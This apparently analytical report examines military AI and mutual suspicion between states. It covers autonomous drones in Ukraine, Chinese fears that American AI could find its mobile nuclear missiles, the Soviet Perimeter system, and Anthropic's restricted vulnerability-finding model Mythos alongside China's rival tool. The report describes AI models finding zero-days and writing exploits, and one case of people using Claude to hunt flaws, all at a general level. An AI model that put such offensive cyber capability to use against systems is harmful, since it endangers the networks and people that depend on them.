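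Armed groups have so far gained skills rather than AI. Members of Latin American drug cartels reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly attack drones. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, but this was before the reported infiltration, so the war cannot explain the increase. Ukraine also reportedly sent about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Syrian rebel group. This aid played only a modest part in the group's campaign, and the group had been making its own drones since 2019.

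A group that wanted autonomous weapons would not necessarily need a state sponsor. Many Ukrainian systems are cheap, and a capable programmer could modify one to remove the human approval step. The group would still need people who know how to use such a drone while an enemy jams it and shoots back, a skill they can learn in a war zone but not by downloading a program.

### From combat tests to great-power racing

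*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, published in August 2026, argues that wars such as this one could speed up arms racing between great powers, making war between them more likely. In its account, combat speeds up the development and spread of military AI, and other states see what works and race to match it.

The paper rates the first step as close to certain, and plenty of evidence supports it. Development cycles in Ukraine have shrunk from years to months. One Ukrainian system, Avengers, flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week in drone footage. Weapons, parts and lessons also pass between Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, so the technology does not stay in one country.

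Most of the second step is argument. Armed forces elsewhere did put more money into drones and counter-drone defences after seeing them in Ukraine, and the Pentagon cited Ukraine's example in its 2026 budget request. Whether this spending makes war more likely depends on three further claims:

- AI may favour the attacker, which would make each side afraid to wait.
- Faster weapons may leave leaders too little time to think in a crisis.
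- Arms races between established rivals have more often ended in war, and the United States and China are established rivals.

Only the last of these rests on a historical pattern, and that pattern is a correlation. The paper gives reasons to doubt the first. Massed armoured assaults in Ukraine now suffer devastating losses to cheap drones, so drones may favour the defender and make attack less tempting. The paper also accepts that much of the spending on autonomous systems may have little to do with any particular war. It concludes that racing will probably intensify, while the added risk of great-power war is "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest". Even its firmer ratings describe the likely direction of a change, not its size.

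### How much of the autonomy is real

Human pilots still fly most of the drones in Ukraine, and those drones cause most of the wounds. By the end of 2025 NORDA Dynamics had supplied more than 50,000 Underdog modules and X-Drone more than 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons, according to the companies. Most of these systems only assist with a target that a person has chosen. A Ukrainian programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* called this "task-level autonomy". An officer who tests new technology for a Ukrainian brigade said that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control.

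Some of the most impressive figures come from people with a commercial interest. According to a sales pamphlet, the Bumblebee drone scored direct hits in more than 70% of autonomous attacks, but its pilots point out that early models had no night camera, so they could not fly after dark. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, the entrepreneur Yaroslav Azhnyuk said there could be thousands of fully autonomous systems by the end of 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, was more cautious in July 2026. He told Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, that a drone that picks its own targets with no radio link had made test strikes in occupied Crimea but had not been mass-produced.

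Governments and manufacturers also have reasons to play autonomy down, as ZALA's chief did. Ukraine officially says it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In June 2026, a report emerged that ten Ukrainian drones had cut their radio links near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, then found and killed Russian soldiers in "Terminator mode". The claim comes from one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv is unlikely ever to confirm it, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Kokhanovskyy might gain from exaggerating, but Kyiv might also gain from staying silent even if the story is true, so outsiders can infer very little from its silence.

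Fully autonomous drones are in use, but on a small scale. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) says a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them is plausible within a few years.

### Jamming or suspicion

Jamming drove most of the development of autonomous weapons during the war. Nazar Bigun, who co-founded NORDA Dynamics, turned to autonomous guidance after front-line pilots told him that their success rates were falling. Russian designers facing Ukrainian jamming arrived at much the same solution, using the same family of Nvidia computers, so the similarity of the weapons is weak evidence that either side copied the other.

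In the earlier example with made-up numbers, a government gained nothing from the weapon itself and built it only in case the rival had it. But a drone that keeps going when its link fails is useful even if the enemy has nothing like it. If that usefulness were worth more than the 2 points the government lost by building the weapon, it would build one even if it didn't suspect the rival of having one.

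Fear of Russia's drones still adds urgency to Ukraine's development of its own. Fedorov described AI-powered drones as the centre of a new arms race and said that Ukraine had to field them quickly in large numbers or risk defeat. But he knew from wreckage that Russia was building them, so he did not have to guess whether it had a secret programme.

Suspicion can grow more easily when nobody has yet recovered a new weapon. A Russian blogger warned that Ukrainian drones were homing in on soldiers' faces and body heat, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Claims Ukraine Is Using AI Drones That Lock Onto Faces*. A Ukrainian channel that studied the footage thought it showed a drone firing a directional explosive charge from about 10 metres. X-Drone has experimented with facial recognition, so the blogger's worry may be justified for later attacks even if the claim about this one was wrong.

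Governments outside the war are in a similar position, because they can read the claims but may never be able to examine the wreckage. Small Wars Journal argues that states may start adapting to fully autonomous weapons before anyone confirms the reports, and that disputed claims have shaped military planning before. It does not name a state that changed its plans because of the Chasiv Yar reports.

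## China's fear that American AI will find its nuclear missiles

A second-strike force consists of the nuclear weapons that would survive a first attack and could then be used to strike back. Even a small one can deter a much stronger enemy, because the enemy has to expect to lose some of its cities. China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, so its deterrent depends on enough of them surviving one. Chinese military researchers now fear that American AI could find so many of China's missiles that retaliation would fail. They cannot examine the American software, so they have to guess how well it works.

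### Why some missiles have to stay hidden

A missile silo is a reinforced shaft in a fixed place, so satellites can photograph it and an accurate warhead can destroy it. A missile on a lorry has far less protection, and a nuclear explosion some distance away could wreck it. It survives only if the attacker does not know where it is when the warheads arrive. Missile submarines also depend on concealment.

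For decades, China had few missiles that could reach the United States. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, drew on Chinese-language sources to argue that China has always sized its nuclear force against its main adversary. In 1958 Mao told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. By the 1980s China's main adversary was the Soviet Union, and China stopped building missiles once the ones it had could hit Soviet cities. That force could do almost nothing to the United States, which was then close to being an ally. After 2011 Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary, but as late as 2019 China had only about 290 warheads, most on missiles that could not reach the American mainland.

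China's missiles would have to survive an American strike and then get past American missile defences. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a country has 100 missiles able to reach its rival. A first strike destroys 90% of them and missile defences shoot down 80% of the rest, so two get through. If better searching raises the share destroyed to 97%, the average number that get through falls to 0.6. The country would need about 333 missiles for two to get through again. A modest improvement in one side's ability to find missiles can therefore give the other a reason to build a much larger arsenal.

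### How AI could help find them

Satellites take far more pictures than analysts can study, and software can search them for likely missile launchers. But launchers are rare, so even accurate software can produce mostly false alarms. If there were 100 launchers among 99,900 ordinary lorries, and the software classified each kind of vehicle correctly 99% of the time, it would flag 99 launchers and 999 lorries. Only 9% of its alarms would be real.

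Combining several sensors, known as sensor fusion, can remove most of these false alarms. A radar satellite might check every vehicle that the camera flagged, or an aircraft might listen for military radio signals. If the second sensor is also right 99% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of the first, 98 launchers and about 10 lorries remain flagged. An attacker could then be fairly sure that each flagged vehicle is a launcher.

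AI could also predict where a launcher will go next. A heavy launcher needs roads and bridges that can bear its weight, as well as places to hide, refuel and change crews. Software trained on years of sightings could learn a unit's habits and direct satellites to its likely locations.

AI could shorten the time between finding a missile launcher and striking it. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour could be up to 10 kilometres away after 15 minutes and 40 kilometres after an hour. If one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres, covering the whole area would take at least 12 warheads after 15 minutes, but at least 178 after an hour. The area grows with the square of the delay, so cutting the delay to a quarter reduces the number of warheads needed to about a sixteenth.

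Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks light and radar. Navies search for them mainly by listening. AI might pick out the faint sound of an engine from the noise of waves and merchant ships, but it cannot detect a sound that no microphone was close enough to record.

As early as the 1980s, the United States tried to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans, in its Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) warned that an ability to find an enemy's nuclear forces is destabilising even if its owner never means to use it, because the enemy cannot be sure of that.

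### What the Chinese studies show

Chris Buckley, chief China correspondent of The New York Times, reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and interviewed experts and former American officials for an article published on 23 November 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, the main fear is that American forces could use AI to detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster.

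Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could use AI and other technologies to cut the time it needs for a nuclear decision from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. In the example above, a launcher could drive 10 to 20 kilometres during the usual decision time, but only 1 kilometre in 90 seconds. It could then keep moving for about half an hour while an intercontinental missile was in flight. Counting both periods, the faster decision would shrink the area the United States had to cover by between a half and three-quarters.

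The researchers were describing capabilities the United States might develop, and they may have been too pessimistic. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, told the newspaper that nobody is handing AI the decision to fire, but that AI will shape all the information leaders use to judge whether they need to. A president deciding in 90 seconds would have little time to question that information.

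Chinese researchers are also working on military uses of AI. *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (Noude, 2026) describes studies on how AI could help hypersonic weapons and ballistic missiles get past enemy defences. These studies concern the Rocket Force, the branch of the Chinese military that controls most of its nuclear missiles. In 2026, two military institutes published an analysis of the danger that AI could amplify false data. That danger would apply to China's own warning systems as well as American ones.

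This evidence doesn't establish what Xi Jinping and his generals believe. The review cites no official Chinese statement that American AI threatens the country's missiles. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told the newspaper that the risks weigh heavily in Beijing's calculations. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, said that China sees AI as making it much harder for its missiles to survive. Both are informed, but they don't speak for the leadership. Xi led a meeting on military uses of AI in July 2026, which shows that he takes the subject seriously but doesn't show that he fears for China's missiles.

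Researchers at military institutes may also have financial reasons to stress a threat. Soviet biologists won money for their laboratories by warning of American genetic weapons, and a Chinese engineer who wants to build better decoys has a similar incentive. A hundred studies may reflect widespread fear, the pursuit of funding, or both.

The belief may be partly right. American companies lead in advanced chips, and Jacob Stokes of CNAS told The New York Times that this lead adds to Chinese worries. But Noude points out that the review does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, especially mobile or concealed ones. If American intelligence agencies could locate them, they would have strong reason to keep it secret, because China would change how it hides its missiles if it found out.

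### Which hedges came before the fear of AI

By late 2026 China had about 620 warheads, more than twice as many as in 2019. The US Department of Defense expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia each have around 1,800 deployed. China has also built about 320 silos in three desert fields and introduced new missiles that can be launched from lorries and submarines. According to the Department of Defense, it has begun building the systems it needs to launch on warning, that is, to fire its missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them.

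| Hedge | When it began | Could fear of AI have started it? |
|---|---|---|
| Road-mobile intercontinental missiles | Deployed by 2010 | No |
| Modern missile submarines | Close to deployment in 2010 | No |
| A much larger arsenal | Leaders set its scale in 2015–16 | Unlikely |
| Desert silos | Construction since 2020 | Possible, but other causes explain them better |
| Launch on warning | Reported since 2020 | Possible, but it also protects silos from any accurate missile |

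*China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, a 2010 article in the journal *International Security*, reported that China had recently deployed its first road-mobile intercontinental missiles and would soon deploy a force of nuclear-powered missile submarines. So China was moving its weapons out of fixed sites well before its researchers began writing about AI in large numbers.

Whether fear of American AI contributed to the larger arsenal is less clear. Zhang dates the decision on its scale to Xi's military reforms of 2015–16, before China published its national AI plan in 2017. The American Third Offset Strategy, announced in 2014, included AI, so Chinese planners may have taken AI into account. But in Zhang's account they worried mainly about American missile defences and counterforce weapons, which target an enemy's nuclear forces. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) noted that China had feared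 American missile defences and precise conventional weapons for decades. Chinese experts had long agreed that the nuclear force needed gradual modernisation, but the country's leaders had other priorities and saw no immediate threat from abroad.

The silos are a strange response to a fear that the United States will get better at finding missiles, because satellites can easily find them. Their value lies in their number. If American planners assigned two warheads to each, 320 silos would use up 640, more than a third of the American warheads now deployed. Unless the attacker knew which silos held missiles, it would have to hit the empty ones too. The silos thus offer some insurance against the loss of mobile launchers, whether American analysts find those launchers with AI or with ordinary photographs.

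China tested a submarine-launched missile on 6 July 2026. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, believe it was a JL-2, which flew more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific in the first test of its full range. From waters near China, the JL-2 could reach Alaska, Guam and Hawaii, but not the American mainland. The Pentagon thinks China has replaced all its deployed JL-2s with the longer-range JL-3. Whether or not American submarines use AI to hunt, the longer range helps a Chinese submarine because it can threaten the same targets from closer to home, where the Chinese navy can protect it.

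*Raising the Minimum* (Goldstein, 2022) attributes China's buildup partly to the steep decline in relations with the United States, American missile defence and American nuclear doctrine. In January 2025 President Trump announced Golden Dome, a large expansion of American air and missile defences. Golden Dome came too late to have started the buildup, but Zhang expects such defences to influence how far China takes it. If so, AI matters most as a reason for China to continue or enlarge a buildup it began for other reasons.

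American officials often see the same programme as a threat. Some think China wants an arsenal equal to America's, the means to coerce its neighbours, or a force for limited nuclear war. China says in a November 2025 white paper, quoted by Zhang, that it "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race". But it said nothing publicly for five years about silos that Western satellites had photographed, and began to show them only in September 2026, according to Jutarnji list's *Nakon godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala što drži u silosima* (2026). This secrecy gives American officials no reason to accept the most innocent explanation for the programme.

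Each side's precautions make the other less willing to accept limits. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) lists American concern about China's buildup among the obstacles to extending it. The New York Times suggested that fear of American AI could make China less open to limiting its arsenal. Zhao's *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (2026) found that the American and Chinese governments each see the other's nuclear strategy as dangerous and their own as a response.

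### Would countermeasures defeat the search?

James Fearon doubts that AI, from current systems to superintelligence, will end mutual nuclear deterrence. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that to escape retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all its enemy's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defence against them. He thinks both are very unlikely.

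A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as intended. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 50 hidden weapons, and the attacks succeeded or failed independently, there would still be a 39% chance that at least one survived. A real attacker would not know its chance of destroying each weapon. Nobody can rehearse such a strike against a real enemy, so even a very good AI would have no test data from which to estimate the odds.

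The defender can also make the search harder. In the earlier example, two sensors reduced the list to 98 launchers and 10 lorries. If the defender adds 1,000 decoys that fool each sensor 99% of the time, about 980 of them end up on the list, and only 9% of the targets are real launchers. That is the same share as with a single sensor and no decoys. A commander can also make a launcher's movements unpredictable by tossing a coin to choose each route. Fearon also cites the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that no computer may be able to do some of the necessary sensor fusion, because the problem is too complex and too much information is missing.

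Other countermeasures are more exotic. Fearon relays a suggestion that if AI made the oceans transparent, missile submarines could move to lakes that enemy navies cannot enter, such as Lake Baikal in Russia or Qinghai Lake in China. A state worried about missile defence could deliver its bombs some other way. Russia's concerns about American defences seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. A state could guard against cyberattacks by disconnecting its nuclear command systems more thoroughly from outside networks. Even if an attack disabled communications, the disruption would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

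This argument is strongest against the idea that one state could confidently disarm another. It is less reassuring about damage limitation, the American aim of reducing the harm an enemy's retaliation could do. A strike that found most of China's missiles would fail Fearon's test but could still leave few enough for American missile defences to intercept. Zhao reports that official American interest in damage limitation has strengthened China's belief that the United States is preparing to fight a nuclear war. Fearon accepts that AI might make a first strike more likely to succeed against forces that did not adapt, but he expects the threatened state to adapt, at some cost and with new dangers from the arms racing that follows. How soon it could do so depends on its politics and its armed forces, and a crisis could come before China has adapted.

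An attacker should also want near certainty before risking its cities, while a defender may act on a small chance that its missiles are about to be destroyed. Rendall and colleagues accept that fears of a first strike may be unjustified, but reply to Fearon that they could still make states "quick on the trigger" in a crisis. Fearon shares some of this concern. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and sees more danger in a crisis where each side fears the other is about to strike.

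Launch on warning protects silos that an enemy has already found, but leaders would have to fire on satellite and radar evidence before any warhead had landed. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) cited China's growing interest in this kind of posture as one reason to ask whether the country's nuclear aims were still as limited as they had traditionally been. Launching in response to a real attack could be consistent with China's no-first-use promise, but if the warning were false, China would start a nuclear war while believing that it was retaliating. More launchers, better decoys and quieter submarines carry less of this risk because they let leaders wait before firing.

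### The Soviet machine for retaliating after the leaders were dead

Soviet leaders worried that an American strike could kill them before they could order retaliation, leaving nobody to launch the surviving missiles. They responded by building Perimeter, often called the "dead hand". Work on it began in 1974, and it entered service in 1985.

Perimeter was only partly automatic. In a crisis, the leadership could switch it on. Sensors then monitored Soviet territory for the light, radiation and ground shock of nuclear explosions, while the system checked whether its links to the high command still worked. If the sensors detected explosions and the links were dead, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. In a test in November 1984, one of these rockets sent a launch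 order to an intercontinental missile.

The Soviet Union never told the United States about the system. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, described it publicly in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Its designers may have feared that the Americans would target the command rockets if they knew about them. But the system could not deter an American planner who didn't know it existed and thought that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent a counterattack.

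The secrecy around Perimeter did not set off a parallel American programme. The United States had its own rockets for broadcasting launch orders from the 1960s, so they cannot have been a response to Perimeter. The fear behind Perimeter did not depend on a hidden weapon either. Soviet leaders could see that American missiles were becoming more accurate and that submarine-launched ones could arrive within minutes, but they did not know whether the United States would use them for a surprise attack on Moscow.

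Perimeter may still have made the Cold War safer in one respect. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, argued that it meant leaders did not need to fire on an uncertain warning, since someone could retaliate even if they waited and were killed. Secrecy did not reduce this benefit, because only Soviet leaders had to trust the system. The danger was that the sensors or the officers might make a mistake when nobody was left to correct it.

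Rendall and colleagues call Perimeter a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They doubt that every nuclear power would refuse it, despite recent promises to keep humans in control. A state that built such a system with modern AI would have to announce it to deter its rivals, who could not easily verify the claim.

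## Claude Mythos and China's answer: a closed cyber model and its copy

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find flaws in software and write attacks that used them. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations. By the end of June a Chinese security company had launched its own version, and in September China's minister of state security named Mythos in a warning about threats to the country's infrastructure. Foreign governments knew that Mythos existed, but they could not find out how well it worked against a defended network or what American intelligence agencies were doing with it.

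### What Anthropic published about Mythos

A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that the developers do not yet know about and so have not fixed. An attacker who finds one still has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something such as take control of the computer. Anthropic reported that in a few weeks Mythos had found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wrote in a technical post that the model could also exploit such flaws when a user told it to.

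One of the flaws was in a virtual machine monitor, a program that runs several systems on one computer and keeps them separate. According to Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), the flaw let a malicious system write to the host computer's memory. An attacker might have used this to take the service offline, but Mythos could not produce a working exploit.

Anthropic withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws because developers had not yet fixed them, so outsiders had to rely on indirect evidence for these. Human reviewers read 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. If the 198 were a random sample, the reviewers would probably agree with the rating in 85% to 93% of all the reports. If Anthropic had picked the clearest cases, the rate of agreement across all the reports would be lower. Outsiders could not repeat the review without seeing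 the reports.

Anthropic also published a cryptographic hash of its description of the flaw in the virtual machine monitor. A hash function turns a document into a short string of characters from which nobody can feasibly recover the document. Once developers have fixed the flaw, Anthropic can release the description, and anyone can run it through the same function. If the strings match, Anthropic must have had the description in April. Until then, the hash does not help outsiders judge whether the flaw is real.

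Anthropic said it was restricting Mythos to give defenders time. Its programme for sharing the model, Project Glasswing, included major technology, security and financial organisations, the Linux Foundation, and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. In September OpenAI adopted a similar policy for its Astra model, planning to release it widely but at first limit its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public, so they had a commercial reason to present their models as powerful as well as a safety reason to restrict them.

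A foreign government could not tell from the fixes whether American agencies were keeping some flaws for themselves. Suppose Mythos finds 1,000 flaws in software that both Americans and Chinese use. If Anthropic and its partners report them all, Chinese users who install the updates become safer too. If an intelligence agency keeps 20 secret, Chinese analysts see 980 fixes and have no way to know that any are missing. Twenty serious flaws could be enough to break into many networks.

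### Tulongfeng, the version built by 360

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360 Security Technology, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" at a conference in Beijing on 24 June. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that he said the model had made finding flaws a hundred times faster and much cheaper. He thought the United States had been "astute" to set up Project Glasswing, but complained that it excluded China. He argued that American organisations could use Mythos to look for flaws in Chinese systems, while Chinese companies could not even see the model.

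This complaint is most persuasive for software that only Chinese organisations use. When a Glasswing member reports a flaw in a web browser used worldwide, Chinese users benefit too. But the members have little reason to examine a control system sold only in China, and an American agency that examined one would have little reason to report the flaws it found.

Zhou concluded that China needed its own Mythos and could not leave such a weapon to others alone. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"* that Zhou's company had two new products: Tulongfeng, its counterpart to Mythos, and Yitianzhen, which automated cyber defence. The company said that China "cannot afford to wait".

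360 claimed that its tools could rival Mythos, but even a long list of reported flaws would not be enough to show this. As a made-up example, suppose Tulongfeng reported 3,000 flaws and officials confirmed 100. The tool would look fairly reliable if they had checked only 150 so far, but very poor if they had checked all 3,000. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Chinese Cyber Firm Claims New AI Tool Rivals Anthropic's Mythos*, noted that it was unclear how anyone could verify the company's claims.

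Zhou said Chinese companies had no access to Mythos, so 360 could presumably compare Tulongfeng only with results published by Anthropic and its partners. The comparison would also depend on the test. A model that finds 25% fewer flaws than its rival may be almost as useful to a defender, but far less useful to an attacker if the flaws it misses are the ones that give access to the best-protected networks.

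He had a commercial interest in the argument. 360 sells security products and would be an obvious supplier if Chinese officials decided that the country needed its own Mythos. Convair was in a similar position when it warned that the United States was undercounting Soviet missile tests.

Tulongfeng appeared only 11 weeks after the announcement of Mythos, so 360 probably had much of the technology already. Fear of Mythos may have led the company to finish Tulongfeng sooner, or only to describe it differently. The two systems have the same purpose, but there is no public evidence that 360 copied the design of Mythos.

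Zhou said that a Chinese equivalent would provide a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability", as nuclear weapons do. Cyber weapons deter less well, because a government can publicly test a nuclear weapon and still use the next one, but if it reveals a software flaw to prove that it could attack, the other side fixes the flaw. It can therefore threaten only in general terms, which a rival may not believe. A better reason for China to want such a tool is that a Chinese company could use it to find and fix flaws in Chinese software, whatever American agencies are doing.

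### What Chinese officials feared

*China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported that by August, Chinese officials were privately worried that the United States could turn Mythos into an offensive cyber weapon. In public, China was promoting cheap, open AI to other countries. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that some Chinese officials were privately discussing forms of arms control. Evan Medeiros, a former US National Security Council official, said in the article that these officials recognised a capability gap that might favour the United States. He had seen little Chinese interest in talks on nuclear weapons or missile defence, but more in talks on AI.

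These accounts of private worry came shortly before a planned meeting between the two countries' leaders. Some officials may have wanted American negotiators to hear about their concerns, though the concerns could still be sincere.

In September Chen Yixin publicly expressed a similar worry in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Chen heads the Ministry of State Security, which runs China's main civilian intelligence service and its secret police. As Martin (2026) reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, Chen named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He wrote that "some countries and organizations" could now quickly find many flaws, link them into a route through a network and carry out complex attacks. He considered this a serious risk to China's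 critical infrastructure, but did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

Chen's article is better evidence of official concern than anything available on AI and China's nuclear missiles, where the published fears came mainly from researchers. But it does not show how likely he thought an American attack was. Cyberattacks were one of six risks he listed, and the first was that "hostile forces" could use AI to spread political rumours and threaten the Communist Party's rule. He also criticised American export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", and described AI as an "international public good". Mythos suited that argument because it was powerful, American and closed.

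He did not mention China's own offensive cyber operations, which the government routinely denies. Earlier in the year, leaked technical documents appeared to show a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. Days before Chen's article, Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to search for software flaws and found several zero-days in a major security product. Anthropic identified two members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. People in China were therefore using other Anthropic models for similar work, even though Chinese organisations were denied access to Mythos.

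### Was the suspicion justified?

The United States was exploring how to use Mythos for attack. Current and former officials said that tests were under way to see whether it could hack into highly protected foreign networks, according to ChinaTechNews. In a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had tried to stop its contractors from using the company's products, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, was still allowed to use Mythos. A senior official who had recently left the government said that giving up the model would have been "unilateral disarmament".

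The NSA also had a defensive use for Mythos. Its senior officials argued that finding and fixing flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be much harder without it. So Chinese officials who feared an offensive programme and American officials who described a defensive one could both have been right.

This evidence does not show that anyone used Mythos to break into a Chinese network. A test of its potential could involve a copy of a foreign system, and an attempt on a real one might have failed. It is also unclear whether the tests had begun when Zhou spoke in June. He was right that American organisations could use the model against Chinese software, but he did not need secret information to know this, because Anthropic had already announced what Mythos could do.

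Martin said in September that reported software flaws had reached record numbers since June, without a proportionate rise in cyberattacks. This is some evidence that criminals had not quickly obtained similar tools. It is much weaker evidence about intelligence agencies, which try to keep their victims from noticing.

American officials also had reasons to be suspicious. Chinese hackers had broken into American infrastructure before Mythos existed, in Volt Typhoon and a similar operation called Salt Typhoon. ChinaTechNews reported that officials feared a Chinese equivalent of Mythos could make such operations more effective. CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons", much as Zhou had. Each country already had cyber operations and would have wanted better tools for them even without news of the other's models.

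### How governments hedged

Some governments responded by trying to protect their networks. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that advanced AI could reshape cyberattack and defence within months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later warned that AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure would arrive within two years. In *Cyber chief*, the agency blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and called for urgent investment.

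This kind of hedging resembles the household in Jervis's example that puts bars on its windows. A hospital that replaces its old software becomes harder to attack without becoming a danger to anyone else. Britain's investment would also help against ordinary criminals, so the government could start without knowing how good any rival's secret model was.

The US government briefly barred foreign nationals, including some Anthropic employees, from using Mythos, then lifted the ban. In August it told leading AI companies that it would review new models for their ability to break into classified systems or help make biological weapons. The review did not cover open models, whose code users can customise, although many of them come from Chinese companies. An executive at a company briefed on the policy objected that open models could be just as dangerous.

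*China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies about restricting access to China's most advanced models. They also discussed using the country's national security law to punish people who stole or leaked Chinese AI technology. Zafar linked the talks to tighter American control of models and mentioned Chinese worry about Mythos. But China was already making it harder for foreign companies to acquire its technology. In April it had stopped Meta from buying the AI start-up Manus, after an investigation that began in January, before Mythos was announced.

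American analysts can now download many Chinese models and measure how well they find software flaws. If the best ones were closed, these analysts would have to rely on company announcements, as Chinese analysts do with Mythos. A restriction meant to protect China's technology could therefore give the United States another reason to prepare for the worst.

Suspicion also spread to ordinary commercial tools. In July China's industry ministry warned that some versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained a "back-door vulnerability" that could send users' data abroad without consent, and told users to remove or upgrade the tool. Constantin (2026) reported in *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* that two committees of the US House of Representatives were meanwhile investigating American companies that built products on Chinese models. Neither action required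 evidence that the other government had used the software to spy.

China's warning also came during a commercial dispute. Anthropic had accused Alibaba of trying to copy its models, and Alibaba had told its staff to stop using Anthropic's tools. But the ministry told users that upgrading would be enough, which is consistent with a technical problem in particular versions. If it had mainly wanted to drive an American company out of the market, it could have told everyone to stop using the tool.

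### The December warning about unnamed ciphers

Cryptography protects messages by making them unreadable to anyone without the right key. RSA, a widely used method, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different hard problem. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve both, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approved replacements known as post-quantum cryptography.

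On 28 July Anthropic announced that researchers using Mythos had weakened two cryptographic methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) identified them as HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a shortened form of AES, a common cipher that scrambles data in repeated rounds. Neither result affected a system in use, so publishing the details put nobody in immediate danger.

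Outsiders can check some results of this kind quickly. As the cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the attack on a weaker version of HAWK runs in a few hours, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the key. The AES attack is faster than before but still impractical, so nobody can confirm it just by running it. A computer can check a formal proof, but experts still have to check that the theorem matches what the researchers claim.

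| Date in 2026 | Company | What it had weakened | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Anthropic | HAWK and a shortened form of AES | Easily for HAWK, with more expert work for AES |
| 22 November | MiniMax, a Chinese AI company | Candidates from past NIST competitions | Easily with the code, since the attacks take seconds to minutes |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Some problems behind newer cryptography, if an attacker has a quantum computer | Yes, from published papers and proofs |
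| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Unnamed methods in use on the internet | No |

On 2 December the NSA described unspecified discoveries by AI companies as a "significant threat" to encryption, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). The agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said jointly that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not reconcile the two statements, and the agencies did not reply to its questions, as the Chinese site ifeng reported in *NSA警告AI企业密码学新发现构成重大威胁 敦促加快后量子密码迁移* (2026).

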